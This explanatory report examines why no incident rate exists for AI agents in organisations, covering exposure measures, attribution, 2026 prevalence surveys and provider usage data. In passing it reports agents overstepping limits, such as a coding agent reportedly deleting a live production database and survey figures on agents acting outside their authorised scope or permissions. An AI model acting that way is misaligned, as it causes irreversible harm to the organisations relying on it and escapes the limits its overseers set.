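# How organisations use AI agents over time, and why nobody knows the incident rate

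## What an incident rate for AI agents would measure

An AI agent is a system, built on a language model, that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal with limited human direction between steps. A coding agent, for example, reads a code base, edits files, runs the tests and submits a change for review. A customer-service agent looks up an order and issues a refund. Many organisations now use agents in their daily operations. In a 2026 survey by the communications company Sinch, 62% of organisations had agents live in customer channels, according to CXM's *Most Enterprises Have Had to Pull a Live AI Agent Offline*.

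An incident rate would measure how often the use of AI agents goes wrong, by dividing the number of incidents by the amount of use over a stated period. A comparable rate in road safety is deaths per vehicle-mile. No published figure gives incidents per unit of AI agent use across organisations.

In their insurance study *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) looked for an equivalent of deaths per vehicle-mile but could estimate only a relative change. The appendix compares two indices for 2023 to 2025. The incident index, which combines media-reported incidents, lawsuits, and the moderation and ban figures that OpenAI and Anthropic disclose, rose to 3.8 times its starting value. The usage index, which combines user numbers, messages, computing volume and business spending, rose to 19.3 times its starting value. If the indices are reliable, incidents per unit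 of use fell by about 80%. But the ratio would fall by the same 80% whether agents cause one incident per hundred sessions or one per million. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that the public datasets cannot yield an absolute rate, that consumer use dominates them, and that the true incidence of failures inside companies is unknown.

### Incidents, severity and near misses

Production means the live systems and processes that an organisation and its customers depend on, as opposed to test or pilot environments. A production incident is an unplanned event in production that disrupts service, loses or exposes data, or causes another harm that needs a response. Severity is the size of that harm. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but was stopped or did no harm.

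Suppose a coding agent at an online shop changes the code that calculates delivery charges, and checkout fails for forty minutes. That is an incident, and a severe one if it happens in the week before Christmas. If an automated test had caught the fault before release, it would have been a near miss. Or suppose the shop's customer-service agent answers a question about a parcel with another customer's address. That is also an incident. It has little effect on service, but a data-protection officer may well rate it as more severe than the checkout failure. If a supervisor had stopped the reply before it was sent, it would have been a near miss.

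Many things that go wrong in an agent's work are neither. A failed command that the agent retries a second later, for example, harms nobody and belongs in a different statistic. *Agents for Everyone* (2026) analysed 153 session logs from a workshop for scientific data curators and found at least one recognised type of agent failure in 49% of them. Counting each of those sessions as an incident would give a rate of 490 per 1,000 sessions.

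The count also depends on how an agent is defined. Trout and colleagues include among agent failures the Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy, which the airline then had to honour. This caused real harm in production, but as they describe it, the chatbot gave a wrong answer and took no action with any tool, so it was not an agent under the definition above.

### Count, exposure and attribution

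An incident rate for AI agents requires a count of incidents, a rule for deciding which incidents to attribute to agents, and a measure of exposure, which is the amount of agent use in which an incident could have occurred. All three are harder to determine for agents than for cars.

An incident rate starts with a count of incidents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) merged 602 candidate reports of agent-related events into 487 records. A malware campaign with many victims gets one record, and so does a single customer's loss. In 184 of the records, a real party suffered a consequence. Most of the others are vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations, which show what could happen to a deployed agent but not that it did. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) puts the lag between an AI incident and its report at days to months,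 so the most recent period tends to look safer than it was.

Exposure is even harder to define, because agents have no standard unit like the miles a car drives. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues, using automated driving as its example, that a crash count can't estimate risk without a defined measure of exposure, since a fleet that drives more has more chances to crash. For agents, exposure could be measured in sessions, hours, tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command) or merged changes to a code base, but the amount of activity each unit represents varies. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026) followed a coding agent through eight database incidents at a large technology company, over 27 sessions, about 3,000 tool calls and about 410 hours. Engineers left sessions open across working days,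 so the hours include long stretches in which nothing ran. A rate per session would count these sessions as equal to those in *Agents for Everyone*, although they averaged roughly 110 tool calls each, compared with 38 in that paper.

Much of that activity also could not have broken anything directly. The agent Pinto studied had broad access to the development environment but narrow access to production, where a person had to run its database queries. Its calls in development could cause harm only through changes that people later released. A strict measure of exposure would count each kind of access separately, but few outsiders could build one. Lin and colleagues observe that the operator of a system often has the fullest records of its use and may also have an interest in the result of the evaluation.

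Attribution means deciding whether to count an incident as caused by an agent, a person or the surrounding system. Pinto's case shows how hard it can be to trace the cause. The agent committed code under the engineer's identity. A label naming an AI tool as co-author appears on 293 of the 1,019 commits, but only two of the five developers used the label, so the true share is higher. A second developer had to approve every change. A coding agent on another platform, Replit, had produced the original code base, which the company imported in one commit of about 241,000 lines. Many defects in those lines surfaced only under live load. If one of them stops the message queue three months later, the cause could be the agent that wrote the code, the people who imported it, or the lack of a realistic test.

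Even clear-cut cases involve both an agent's action and the access that allowed it. A coding agent on Replit reportedly deleted a live production database in July 2025, which it could do only because it had write access. Kumar and colleagues marked the agent's role as debatable in 113 of their records. The share of agent-caused records with real harm ranges from 27% to 42%, depending on how those 113 are classified. Sinch reports that organisations could not fully diagnose 16% of their agent rollbacks because they lacked an audit trail.

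A broad rule would count every incident in which an agent's code or action played a part, and a narrow one only those that an agent set off without a person's approval. A manager usually wants to know how many incidents would not have happened if people had done the work. Neither rule measures this, because it requires a comparison group.

### A worked example

Consider an invented company whose agents cause 6 incidents in a year and 12 in the next, under the same attribution rule.

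| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-caused incidents | 6 | 12 |
| Sessions | 40,000 | 160,000 |
| Tool calls | 2,000,000 | 16,000,000 |
| Merged changes | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Incidents per 1,000 sessions | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| Incidents per million tool calls | 3 | 0.75 |
| Incidents per 1,000 merged changes | 0.75 | 1.2 |

The number of incidents doubles while the rate per session halves, so a newspaper could accurately report either a rise or a fall. The rate per tool call falls further, because sessions have grown longer. The rate per merged change rises by 60%, because incidents double while merged changes grow by only a quarter, despite much heavier use of the agents. This last measure is similar to the change failure rate that software teams already track, which is the share of deployments that cause a failure needing a fix or a rollback. Which measure matters depends on the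 decision. An insurer pricing a year of heavy use might look at the rate per session or per call, and an engineering manager at the rate per change.

The incident counts are also so small that the apparent halving of the rate could be chance. If incidents occur independently of each other, 6 observed incidents are consistent with an underlying yearly average of about 2 to 13, and 12 with about 6 to 21 (95% intervals). Per 1,000 sessions, that is 0.06 to 0.33 in year one and 0.04 to 0.13 in year two, so the ranges overlap.

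### Prevalence, and whom one follows

Most published figures about trouble with agents are prevalences. Prevalence is the share of organisations that report at least one incident in a period, whatever their amount of use. The Sinch survey, which drew on 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries according to the University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*, supplies a close relative of one: among organisations that had put a customer-facing agent into service, 74% had since rolled it back or shut it down, as CXM reports. A company that withdrew an agent after a hundred conversations counts the same there as one that did so after ten million. (A rollback is also not quite an incident, since a company may withdraw an agent as a precaution.)

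Prevalence rises as organisations use agents more, even if the risk per session stays the same. If an organisation runs n sessions and each carries the same small, independent risk r of an incident, the chance of at least one incident is 1 − e^(−rn). At the invented company's first-year rate of 0.15 incidents per 1,000 sessions, an organisation with 1,000 sessions a year has a 14% chance of at least one incident that year, and one with 40,000 sessions has a chance of more than 99%.

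A second difficulty is that the trend a survey finds can depend on whether it follows the same organisations. Most annual surveys are repeated cross-sections, which draw a fresh sample each round, whereas a panel follows the same units through time. Suppose 100 organisations use agents and 40% of them report an incident this year. Next year 60% of them do, but 200 newcomers with small pilots have joined them, and only 15% of the newcomers report one. A cross-section of all 300 would show prevalence falling from 40% to 30%, while a panel of the original 100 would show it rising to 60%.

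*When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) tracks how public code repositories reacted when providers shut down a language model their software relied on. It includes a small panel of 85 repositories that went through this more than once. In this group, 73% waited until after the shutdown to switch models the first time, and 73% did so on later occasions, though the median delay after shutdown fell from 45 days to 22. Newcomers cannot explain either result, because the same repositories are compared each time. With only 85 repositories, though, the data are consistent with a true change in the share of up to 13 points in either direction.

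### Why the second year may differ from the pilot

A pilot is usually too small to detect a rate as low as the one in the example. At 0.15 incidents per 1,000 sessions, 86% of pilots with 1,000 sessions would have no incidents. Zero incidents in 1,000 sessions is also statistically compatible with a true rate as high as about 3 per 1,000, twenty times the rate in the example.

The agent that enters its second year is also no longer quite the agent of the pilot. Levy and Berger (2026), in *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry*, begin from a case in the legal department of a large aerospace company. Staff there had built an agent, and it had begun to handle sensitive work. Someone asked how anybody would find out if it stopped working correctly, and who would receive the alert. No one could answer. Levy and Berger sort the ways in which such long-lived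 agents fail into nine classes, each with a matching check:

| Failure class | What someone has to keep checking |
|---|---|
| Model dependency | The model is still available, and the agent tolerates changes to it |
| Tool invocation | Connected tools run and return the expected fields |
| Retrieval | Required sources are within reach and test queries find the right material |
| Permission and credential | Access rights and connections remain active |
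| Output contract | Output keeps the format that later steps need |
| Workflow and scheduling | Steps run in order and on time, and notices reach someone |
| Semantic degradation | Answers to sample prompts still meet expectations |
| Ownership | The agent has a current owner and a route for raising problems |
| Governance | Inventory, version history, audit trail and retirement rules are in place |

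They call the list non-exhaustive and tested it only on six scenarios of their own making, so it doesn't show how common each class is. Its most useful point for measurement is about silent degradation. An agent with stale sources or reduced data access can keep producing plausible output, so harm can accumulate without anyone recording an incident.

Other work supports several of the classes. Providers retire models on their own schedule, and Kim estimates that 82% of migrations away from a retired model came after its shutdown date. Not all of that software had broken, and most of it was simpler than an agent, but some had failed silently, including an application that identified every dog breed as a golden retriever. An organisation can also miss the warning if the provider e-mails it to a contractor's account. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes how providers update hosted models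 without changing the address at which software calls them.

Connected tools change in the same way. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) documents an identically worded command that created a public code repository under one version of a GitHub connector and a private one under the next. In *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), the share of remote tool servers that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% within twelve weeks. Permissions can also widen without anyone deciding that they should. In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) found that 412 of 580 backward-compatible changes to already approved tools widened what those tools would accept.

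An agent's stored notes may also become less reliable over time. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) ran agents with memory through 50 to 200 simulated sessions. Accuracy gradually fell overall, as summaries dropped details and agents retrieved similar entries instead of the right one or kept using outdated facts. The simulations scored agents on question-answering and did not measure production incidents.

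People also change, and they check an agent less once it has behaved for six months. *Memory as Infrastructure* (Helwig, 2026) gives anecdotal but plausible evidence. In Helwig's eight-month software project, one automatic warning appeared on roughly four in five of the prompts it screened, and it was useful so rarely that readers skimmed it.

But failures in the same project also became rarer over time. Helwig logged 78,933 runs of the small scripts that maintain his coding agent's memory, and 85 of them failed. All but one of those failures came in the first three weeks of a record that covers about two months, and most types of failure stopped once he had fixed their cause. This is a single project, reported by the person who built the system, and a failed script is far from a production incident. Still, the average of about 1.1 failures per 1,000 runs understates the failure rate in the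 first three weeks and overstates it afterwards. An annual incident rate for agents could hide the same kind of change, which only records that follow the same agents over time would reveal.

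## Surveys of organisations that use agents

Surveys are the main public source on how many organisations use AI agents and how many have had trouble with them. None of the surveys below reports on the same organisations over time, and only one gives the number of incidents per organisation.

### Changes in use

The longest series comes from the UK's Office for National Statistics. The share of businesses with ten or more employees that use at least one AI technology rose from about 12% in September 2023 to about 35% in June 2026. Among firms with 250 or more employees, 49% use AI, compared with 28% of those with fewer than ten. AI technology includes much more than agents, so these figures give only an upper limit on agent use.

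If the number of firms has stayed roughly constant, at most 12 of every 35 firms using AI in 2026 were already using it in 2023. The rest are newcomers, and there are enough of them to distort the trend in any survey that draws a new sample of AI users each time.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examines how companies run agents. It draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents, recruited through a Berkeley conference, an industry meetup, an online course and professional networks. The main results come from the 86 responses that described a system in production or in a pilot.

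Of these agents, 68% take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 74% depend mainly on people to evaluate their work. About half (52%) mainly serve the company's employees, and 40% serve outside customers. Teams said in interviews that they release agents internally first because mistakes do less harm there and people can watch the agents more closely. Even when the users are customers, the agent typically assists a specialist who checks its output.

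An agent that stops after ten steps has few chances to do damage before a person checks its work. Many of its mistakes will be near misses because the reviewer catches them. An incident rate for such agents would reflect both the agent and the reviewer, so a company that removed the reviewer could not assume the rate would stay the same.

The study covers a single period, from April to November 2025, so it can't show whether companies are loosening these limits. Pan and colleagues advise against reading the results as fixed prevalence estimates. The samples are also small. If all 86 respondents answered the question about steps, the true share could be anywhere from about 58% to 78% because of random error alone, and several other questions had only 53 to 69 answers. People who attend conferences about agents may also run them more carefully or more adventurously than most.

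One interview finding relevant to use beyond the first year is that a newer model can break an agent's workflow, because the prompts and checks around it depend on how the old model behaved. At least one team kept old models running alongside new ones for this reason. An incident rate for such a company's agent would mix incidents from both versions.

### VentureBeat's fall from 75% to 56%

The sharpest change in any of these surveys appeared within a single month. The trade publication VentureBeat asked whether organisations let changes into production based on automated evaluations, without human review, or are building towards that within a year. Among respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, 75% said yes in July 2026 and 56% in August (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*).

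The 56% is made up of 32% who already allow such changes, but only for specific low-risk agents or types of change, and 24% who are building towards it. A further 42% expect to keep human review for the foreseeable future, up from 20% in July. The 56% therefore includes plans, which can change in a month much more easily than production systems can.

The change in respondents' job roles, which Plumb considers as a possible explanation for the fall, should have raised the figure slightly. People with the final say over AI purchases made up 44% of respondents in July and 53% in August. In July, 88% of them said yes, and the overall figure of 75% implies that about 65% of the other respondents did. With August's mix of people and July's answers, the overall figure would have been about 77%. Among those with the final say, the share who said yes fell from 88% to 61%.

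Chance alone is also unlikely to explain the fall. About 118 of the August survey's 140 respondents worked at organisations that deploy autonomous agents. If July's group was about as large, a 95% interval for the fall is roughly 7 to 31 points.

However, that calculation assumes two random samples from the same population, and VentureBeat surveyed two separate, self-selected groups of its readers and panel members. The share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, which suggests that the groups differed, because companies usually adopt new tools more slowly. But answers about where reliability spending would grow barely changed, with human review at 31% and then 30%.

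Plumb interprets the fall as a meaningful shift within the surveyed organisations. The data can't establish that, because nobody asked the same organisations twice. Some of the fall may well be real, but how much is uncertain, and the survey has no evidence about the cause.

### The incident surveys of 2026

Ten surveys published in 2026 give figures for problems with agents, or with AI more generally, ranging from 47% to 98%. The highest comes from Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026), which the data-security company Rubrik supported. *Majority Of Indian Firms Hit By AI Agent Incident* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that the software company ServiceNow found 92% among Indian organisations. *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an IBM-commissioned survey of large employers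 in Europe and the Gulf. *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias* (Mills, 2026) covers the standards body BSI's survey of businesses about AI failures.

Sinch's figure on rollbacks belongs in the same group, as does a survey by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) for Cequence Security, covered in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026). The software company Dataiku produced the UK figure in *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026). The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, ran two surveys for different sponsors. It published one in *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), and *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds* (Salivio, 2026) reports the other.

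| Survey and sponsor | Share | What respondents reported | Who answered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economist Enterprise, for Rubrik | 98% | Their organisation has had a disruptive agent-related incident | 804 senior executives at firms with revenue of US$500m or more, in nine countries, all running agents; December 2025 to January 2026 | Economist Enterprise |
| ServiceNow | 92% | An AI agent security incident in the past year | 500 security leaders in India | ETV Bharat |
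| IBM | 80% | An AI-related incident reached the board or senior leadership in the past year | 3,221 executives at employers with 1,000 or more staff, in eight countries; September 2026 | Nordqvist |
| BSI | 75% | An AI failure in the past year | Businesses; published October 2026 | Mills |
| Sinch | 74% | They rolled back or shut down a customer-facing agent after deployment | 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries | University of Georgia |
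| Cloud Security Alliance, for Token Security | 65% | An AI agent-related incident in the past year | 418 IT and security professionals; January 2026 | Salivio |
| EMA, for Cequence Security | 65% | An agent acted outside its intended scope or authorised access | 202 technology and security leaders at organisations with 1,000 or more staff | Mascellino |
| VentureBeat | 61% | An agent or other language-model feature passed internal tests, then caused a customer-facing failure, in the past year | Respondents whose organisations test before release; August 2026 | Plumb |
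| Dataiku | Over half | An agent "went rogue" and affected the business or its customers | UK firms | Cawley |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Zenity | 47% | A security incident involving an AI agent in the past year | 445 IT and security professionals; September and November 2025 | Cloud Security Alliance |

### Different events under similar names

Much of the difference between the surveys' figures comes from what each survey counts. EMA's 65% is the clearest example, because its answers separate harm from near misses. According to TechInformed, 29% of respondents reported a measurable impact on the organisation, such as data exposure or financial, operational or reputational consequences, and 36% reported a near miss that someone caught before it had a material effect. If only harm counts as an incident, the figure falls from 65% to 29%. With 202 respondents, the margin of random error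 is about six points either way.

Survey results can depend heavily on how uncertain answers are counted. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Zenity, 53% of organisations said their agents had exceeded their intended permissions, and only 8% said their agents never do so. Zenity's chief executive then described scope violations as routine for nine in ten organisations. He seems to have counted everyone who did not answer "never", including the roughly 39% who gave neither answer.

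The same organisation's two surveys differ by 18 points. The first asked about security incidents involving an agent and the second about agent-related incidents, a broader term that could include an outage or a wrong refund. Chance can't explain the gap, since its 95% interval is about 11 to 25 points. A real increase probably doesn't explain most of it either, because the surveys took place only two to four months apart and both asked about the past year, so they cover mostly the same period.

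Other surveys use definitions even further from production incidents caused by agents. IBM's 80% covers AI in general and includes data exposure, security breaches and errors in AI-driven decisions. It also measures escalation, so it may include a minor error that embarrassed a director and miss a serious outage that a team fixed without reporting it upwards. The respondents were executives, so some may have counted any incident they had heard about as escalated. BSI's "AI failure" is equally broad. McKinsey's *The password to success* reports that 80% of organisations have met "risky behaviors" from agents, a phrase that can include behaviour with no consequences.

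Some of the rollbacks that Sinch reports were precautionary. According to the University of Georgia, though, the most common trigger was exposure of customer data. This suggests that many of the rollbacks followed real harm.

Surveys also differ in the period they cover. Most of those in the table asked about the past year, but Economist Enterprise reports the share of organisations that have "already experienced" an incident, with no stated time limit. A longer period produces a higher prevalence even if the risk stays the same. For example, if every firm had a 50% chance of an incident each year, regardless of its history, about three-quarters would have at least one over two years.

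### Who answers, and what they can know

A respondent can report only the incidents that someone noticed and passed on. In the Economist Enterprise study, two-thirds of organisations lacked full visibility into their agents. Only 16% of respondents in the Zenity survey had high confidence that they could detect threats specific to agents. In EMA's survey, 46% could not easily produce a complete record of what a given agent had done over the previous 30 days. A "no" from such an organisation may mean only that nobody saw anything. (Some firms also have agents that nobody registered: 37% of the Indian organisations found at least one in production during the past year.)

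Many organisations have no formal record of AI incidents to consult when they answer a survey. Mills reports that 47% of businesses in BSI's survey have a formal process for managing AI incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *BSI Warns of Looming AI Governance Crisis* describes an earlier BSI study, in which about a third of businesses had a process for logging concerns or inaccuracies and 29% had one for managing incidents in a timely way. The wording differs too much to treat 29% and 47% as a trend. But in both surveys more than half of businesses lacked such a process, so many probably answer questions about incidents from memory.

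In Sinch's survey, 74% of organisations had rolled back an agent, compared with 81% of those with the most mature governance. Sinch's chief product officer, Daniel Morris, attributes the difference to these organisations seeing failures sooner. That is plausible, but they may also run more agents, or run them in riskier settings. If Morris is right, a company that improves its monitoring could report more incidents than the year before even though its agents caused fewer.

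Respondents' jobs also affect which incidents they hear about. A security leader may hear of every blocked attempt to read a restricted file, while a vice-president may hear only of the cases that needed a lawyer. In EMA's survey, 91% of respondents worked in technology functions. Economist Enterprise surveyed business decision-makers at vice-president level or above, who might be expected to know of fewer incidents, yet its figure is the highest in the table. Differences in definitions, or in the firms surveyed, must outweigh any effect of the respondents' jobs.

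### Sampling and sponsors

The surveys also sampled different populations. Everyone in the Economist Enterprise study worked at an organisation with agents in operation and at least US$500 million in revenue. EMA included organisations that were "deploying or evaluating" agents, according to Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research*, and about half of its respondents worked at organisations with 1,000 to 2,499 employees. An organisation that is still evaluating agents has had far less chance of a production incident than a multinational with agents in every department, so the Economist Enterprise study should have produced the higher figure even if the questions had been identical.

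A larger sample does not make a survey's respondents more representative. IBM's survey had 3,221 respondents, which reduces the random error to about 1.4 percentage points either way, but that margin does not account for differences between the people who answered and those who didn't. Someone whose agent has just exposed customer records may be more likely to complete a questionnaire on agent security than someone with nothing to report.

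No statistics agency produced any figure in the table, and nearly all of the companies behind the figures sell something related to the problem. Rubrik sells products that undo agents' mistakes, and the study it supported found that only 30% of organisations have robust, tested ways to do so. Zenity monitors agents while they run, and its chief executive concluded from its survey that the risk lies in what agents do once they are running. Sinch sells communications infrastructure, and its survey found that satisfaction with that infrastructure predicted successful deployment better than governance or investment did.

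A sponsor is more likely to influence a survey through the choice of questions and headline result than by inventing answers, and none of this shows that anyone invented answers. Zenity helped write the questionnaire for its survey, and the Cloud Security Alliance discloses that Token Security did the same for the other. The Alliance's own analysts interpreted the data both times. Coverage of the Cequence survey led with 65%, although Cequence could have led with the 29% of organisations that suffered an impact.

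These interests probably push the headline figures up, while missed incidents push them down. Nobody can tell from the surveys alone which effect is larger. The safest conclusion is that many large organisations that use agents have had some kind of trouble with them, and that between a quarter and nearly all have had an incident, depending on the definition.

### Why a prevalence cannot give a rate

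A random sample of organisations with perfect records and a shared definition would still not yield an incident rate. In the formula P = 1 − e^(−rn), let r now be the risk per action and n the number of agent actions in a year. Suppose that agents everywhere cause one incident per 100,000 actions:

| Agent actions in a year | Expected incidents | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
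| 100,000 | 1 | 63.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| 10,000,000 | 100 | Practically 100% |

All four firms have equally safe agents, but prevalence would rise from 9.5% to 63.2% if every firm moved from the first row to the second within a year.

Converting prevalence, the share of firms that had at least one incident, into an incident rate requires knowing how many actions the firms' agents took. If all firms are alike, a prevalence of 65% corresponds to an average of about 1.05 incidents per firm. That is about 10 incidents per 100,000 actions if each firm's agents took 10,000 actions, but about 0.1 if they took a million. The same survey result is therefore consistent with rates that differ by a factor of a hundred, and none of the published prevalences comes with a count of actions.

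Knowing average use would not be enough either. If half the firms in a group run 10,000 actions a year and half run a million, all at the true rate of one incident per 100,000 actions, prevalence would be about 55% and average use would be 505,000 actions. Putting those two numbers into the formula gives about 0.16 incidents per 100,000 actions, less than a sixth of the true rate, because prevalence counts each heavy user only once, however many incidents it has.

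For the same reason, a very high prevalence is little guide to how many incidents firms have. A figure of 98% could come from a group of similar firms averaging about four incidents each, or from a group in which 2% had none and the rest had hundreds.

### The survey with a count of incidents

*Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026), from the IBM Institute for Business Value, counts incidents, whereas the other surveys rely on prevalence. IBM and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 2,000 technology executives between January and April 2026. The executives' organisations had an average of 54 agent incidents in the previous year, of which 17% were severe and took more than four hours to contain.

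The executives expected their organisations to run an average of 1,661 agents by 2027, 38% more than at the time of the survey, which implies an average of about 1,200 in early 2026. Dividing the 54 incidents by 1,200 agents gives about 4.5 incidents per 100 agents a year, including about 0.8 severe ones. This rough estimate is the closest that any of these surveys comes to an incident rate.

The number of agents is uncertain. IBM also reports expected growth of 60% to 87% across regions, which is hard to reconcile with 38% overall. The regional figures would put the current average closer to 900 or 1,000 agents. Many of the agents probably went into service during the year, so the average number running over the whole period was lower still. A few very large organisations could also dominate both averages, since those surveyed have between 250 and 800,000 employees.

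The number of agents is also a poor measure of exposure, because one agent may answer ten questions a week while another processes every invoice. IBM estimates that each agent makes hundreds or thousands of decisions a day. If 1,200 agents each make 100 decisions a day, 54 incidents a year is about 1.2 per million decisions. If they each make 1,000, the rate is about 0.12 per million. This tenfold difference comes entirely from the range in IBM's estimate, which IBM did not present as a measurement.

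The count of incidents may be even less reliable. Fifty-four a year is about one a week, from more than a thousand agents that together make at least a hundred thousand decisions a day. Agents at these organisations may go wrong that rarely, or executives may hear only about the worst cases or give a rough guess.

IBM's average is also hard to reconcile with the prevalence figures. If every organisation averaged 54 incidents a year, almost none would go a year without one. Yet 53% of respondents in the Zenity survey reported no security incident, or did not know of one. Either the two surveys count different events, or most of IBM's incidents come from a minority of organisations with many agents.

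IBM says that incidents rise in proportion to the number of agents where governance is weak, but that "incident rates stay relatively flat" where it is strong. A proportional rise already means a constant rate per agent, so IBM appears to mean that the number of incidents stays flat in well-governed organisations. Their rate per agent would then fall as they add agents. That would be an important finding if it held up, but IBM compares different organisations without following any of them over time, and it cautions that such associations do not prove causation. Sinch's higher rollback figure among well-governed companies does not necessarily contradict IBM's claim, because withdrawing a faulty agent early could be how they keep incidents down.

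To calculate a proper incident rate, IBM would need to know how many actions each organisation's agents took in the same year as its incidents. Few executives could supply that number from memory. In the same survey, 70% said teams deploy technology faster than the IT department can track it.

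## Usage records from AI providers and public code repositories

The companies that supply AI agents have much of the information that executives can't recall for a survey, because their software automatically records what each agent does (these records are called telemetry). Public code repositories also contain evidence of use, since many coding agents leave traces in the projects they change. Both sources describe use in more detail than the surveys do, but neither shows how often agents cause production incidents.

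### What a provider can see

How much a provider sees depends on who built the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from late 2025 and early 2026 on Claude Code, the company's own coding agent, and on the public API, through which other companies' software calls Anthropic's models. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, including when the user approves an action or interrupts. On the API, it sees individual tool calls across thousands of customers but cannot reliably link them into sessions.

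Anthropic can see little of what happens after a tool call. If an agent orders a financial trade, the company can't tell whether the trade took place or was part of a test. A customer's staff may also check the agent's work later, in a system Anthropic can't access. If a customer's checkout fails three weeks after an agent changed the checkout code, the provider's records would not connect the two events. A provider could therefore measure how much agents are used, but calculating an incident rate would also require incident counts from another source.

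Privacy rules also kept the researchers from reading the underlying data, so they had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, classify it. In their checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement in a tool call, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The figures for human oversight below are therefore upper limits.

### Longer runs and fewer approvals

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median stayed at about 45 seconds, but the duration that only one run in a thousand exceeds rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat from mid-January.

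The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests to Anthropic that better models were not the only cause. But the number of users also doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from holiday may have moved from hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. Because the users changed, these figures, like those from most of the surveys, can't show whether any particular organisation gave its agents more freedom.

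Anthropic also found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users at 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of runs, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching for problems.

That is plausible, but the comparison may exaggerate how much individuals change. Anthropic published the approval figures on 18 February 2026, and they cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start, and people who gave up after a bad experience never reached 750 sessions. Following the same users from their 50th session to their 750th would show how much individuals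 change.

Interruptions also should not be counted as near misses. In a sample of 500,000, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% happened because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Even a correction may have prevented an incident or only changed a variable name.

One result covers a single organisation over time. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session among Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. However, few companies know an agent as well as its maker does, and a task completed in a session can still lead to a failure in production later.

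### The share of irreversible actions

Anthropic analysed a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through its public API. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

The 0.8% is neither an incident rate nor an upper limit on one. Most emails to customers do no harm, and many reversible actions can. A company can roll back a faulty patch, but its customers may have been unable to pay for the forty minutes before it did so. (Deploying fixes to live web applications was one of the riskier groups of actions in the sample, with an average risk score of 3.6 out of 10.)

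A small share of calls can also add up to many actions. The database agent that Pinto followed averaged about 110 tool calls per session. If 0.8% of its calls had been irreversible, it would have averaged roughly one irreversible action per session.

Some form of human involvement was also less common on harder tasks, accompanying 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones. Agents that make many calls count for more in these averages, and nearly half of all calls came from software engineering. The mix of tasks may differ at other providers. Anthropic cites a 2025 analysis of usage data from Perplexity, an AI search company, in which productivity and learning tasks dominated.

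### How the work changed over seven months

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The share spent operating software, which includes deploying, configuring and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21%, and the combined share for writing and data analysis rose from about 10% to 20%.

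April sessions were therefore about one and a half times as likely as October sessions to consist mainly of operating software. That work is often closer to production than writing code is, so the same number of sessions may have carried more risk. The incident rate per session could then rise even if the agent had become no less reliable at any task. Fixing may have fallen because less code was breaking or because people were bringing other kinds of work.

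The sessions came from about 235,000 people, an average of 1.7 each, so the data show little about how any one person's use changed and nothing about how an organisation's did. They also exclude non-interactive use, in which agents run without exchanging messages with a person. Anthropic says this is a substantial share of activity, and errors may be most likely to go unnoticed there. The company also says it can't measure real-world outcomes, such as whether anyone used the code.

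### Traces of agents in public projects

Anyone can inspect a public code repository, so researchers can study these without a provider's cooperation. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) searched 128,018 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub for signs of coding agents. Each project had at least 10 stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark), 5,000 lines of code and 100 commits (saved sets of changes). The signs included instruction files written for agents, commits that named an agent as co-author, and branch names typical of agents.

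By 21 February 2026, 12.1% of projects had agent-related files or settings. Another 10.1% had no such files but had commits or proposed changes that showed an agent's involvement, for a total of 22.2%.

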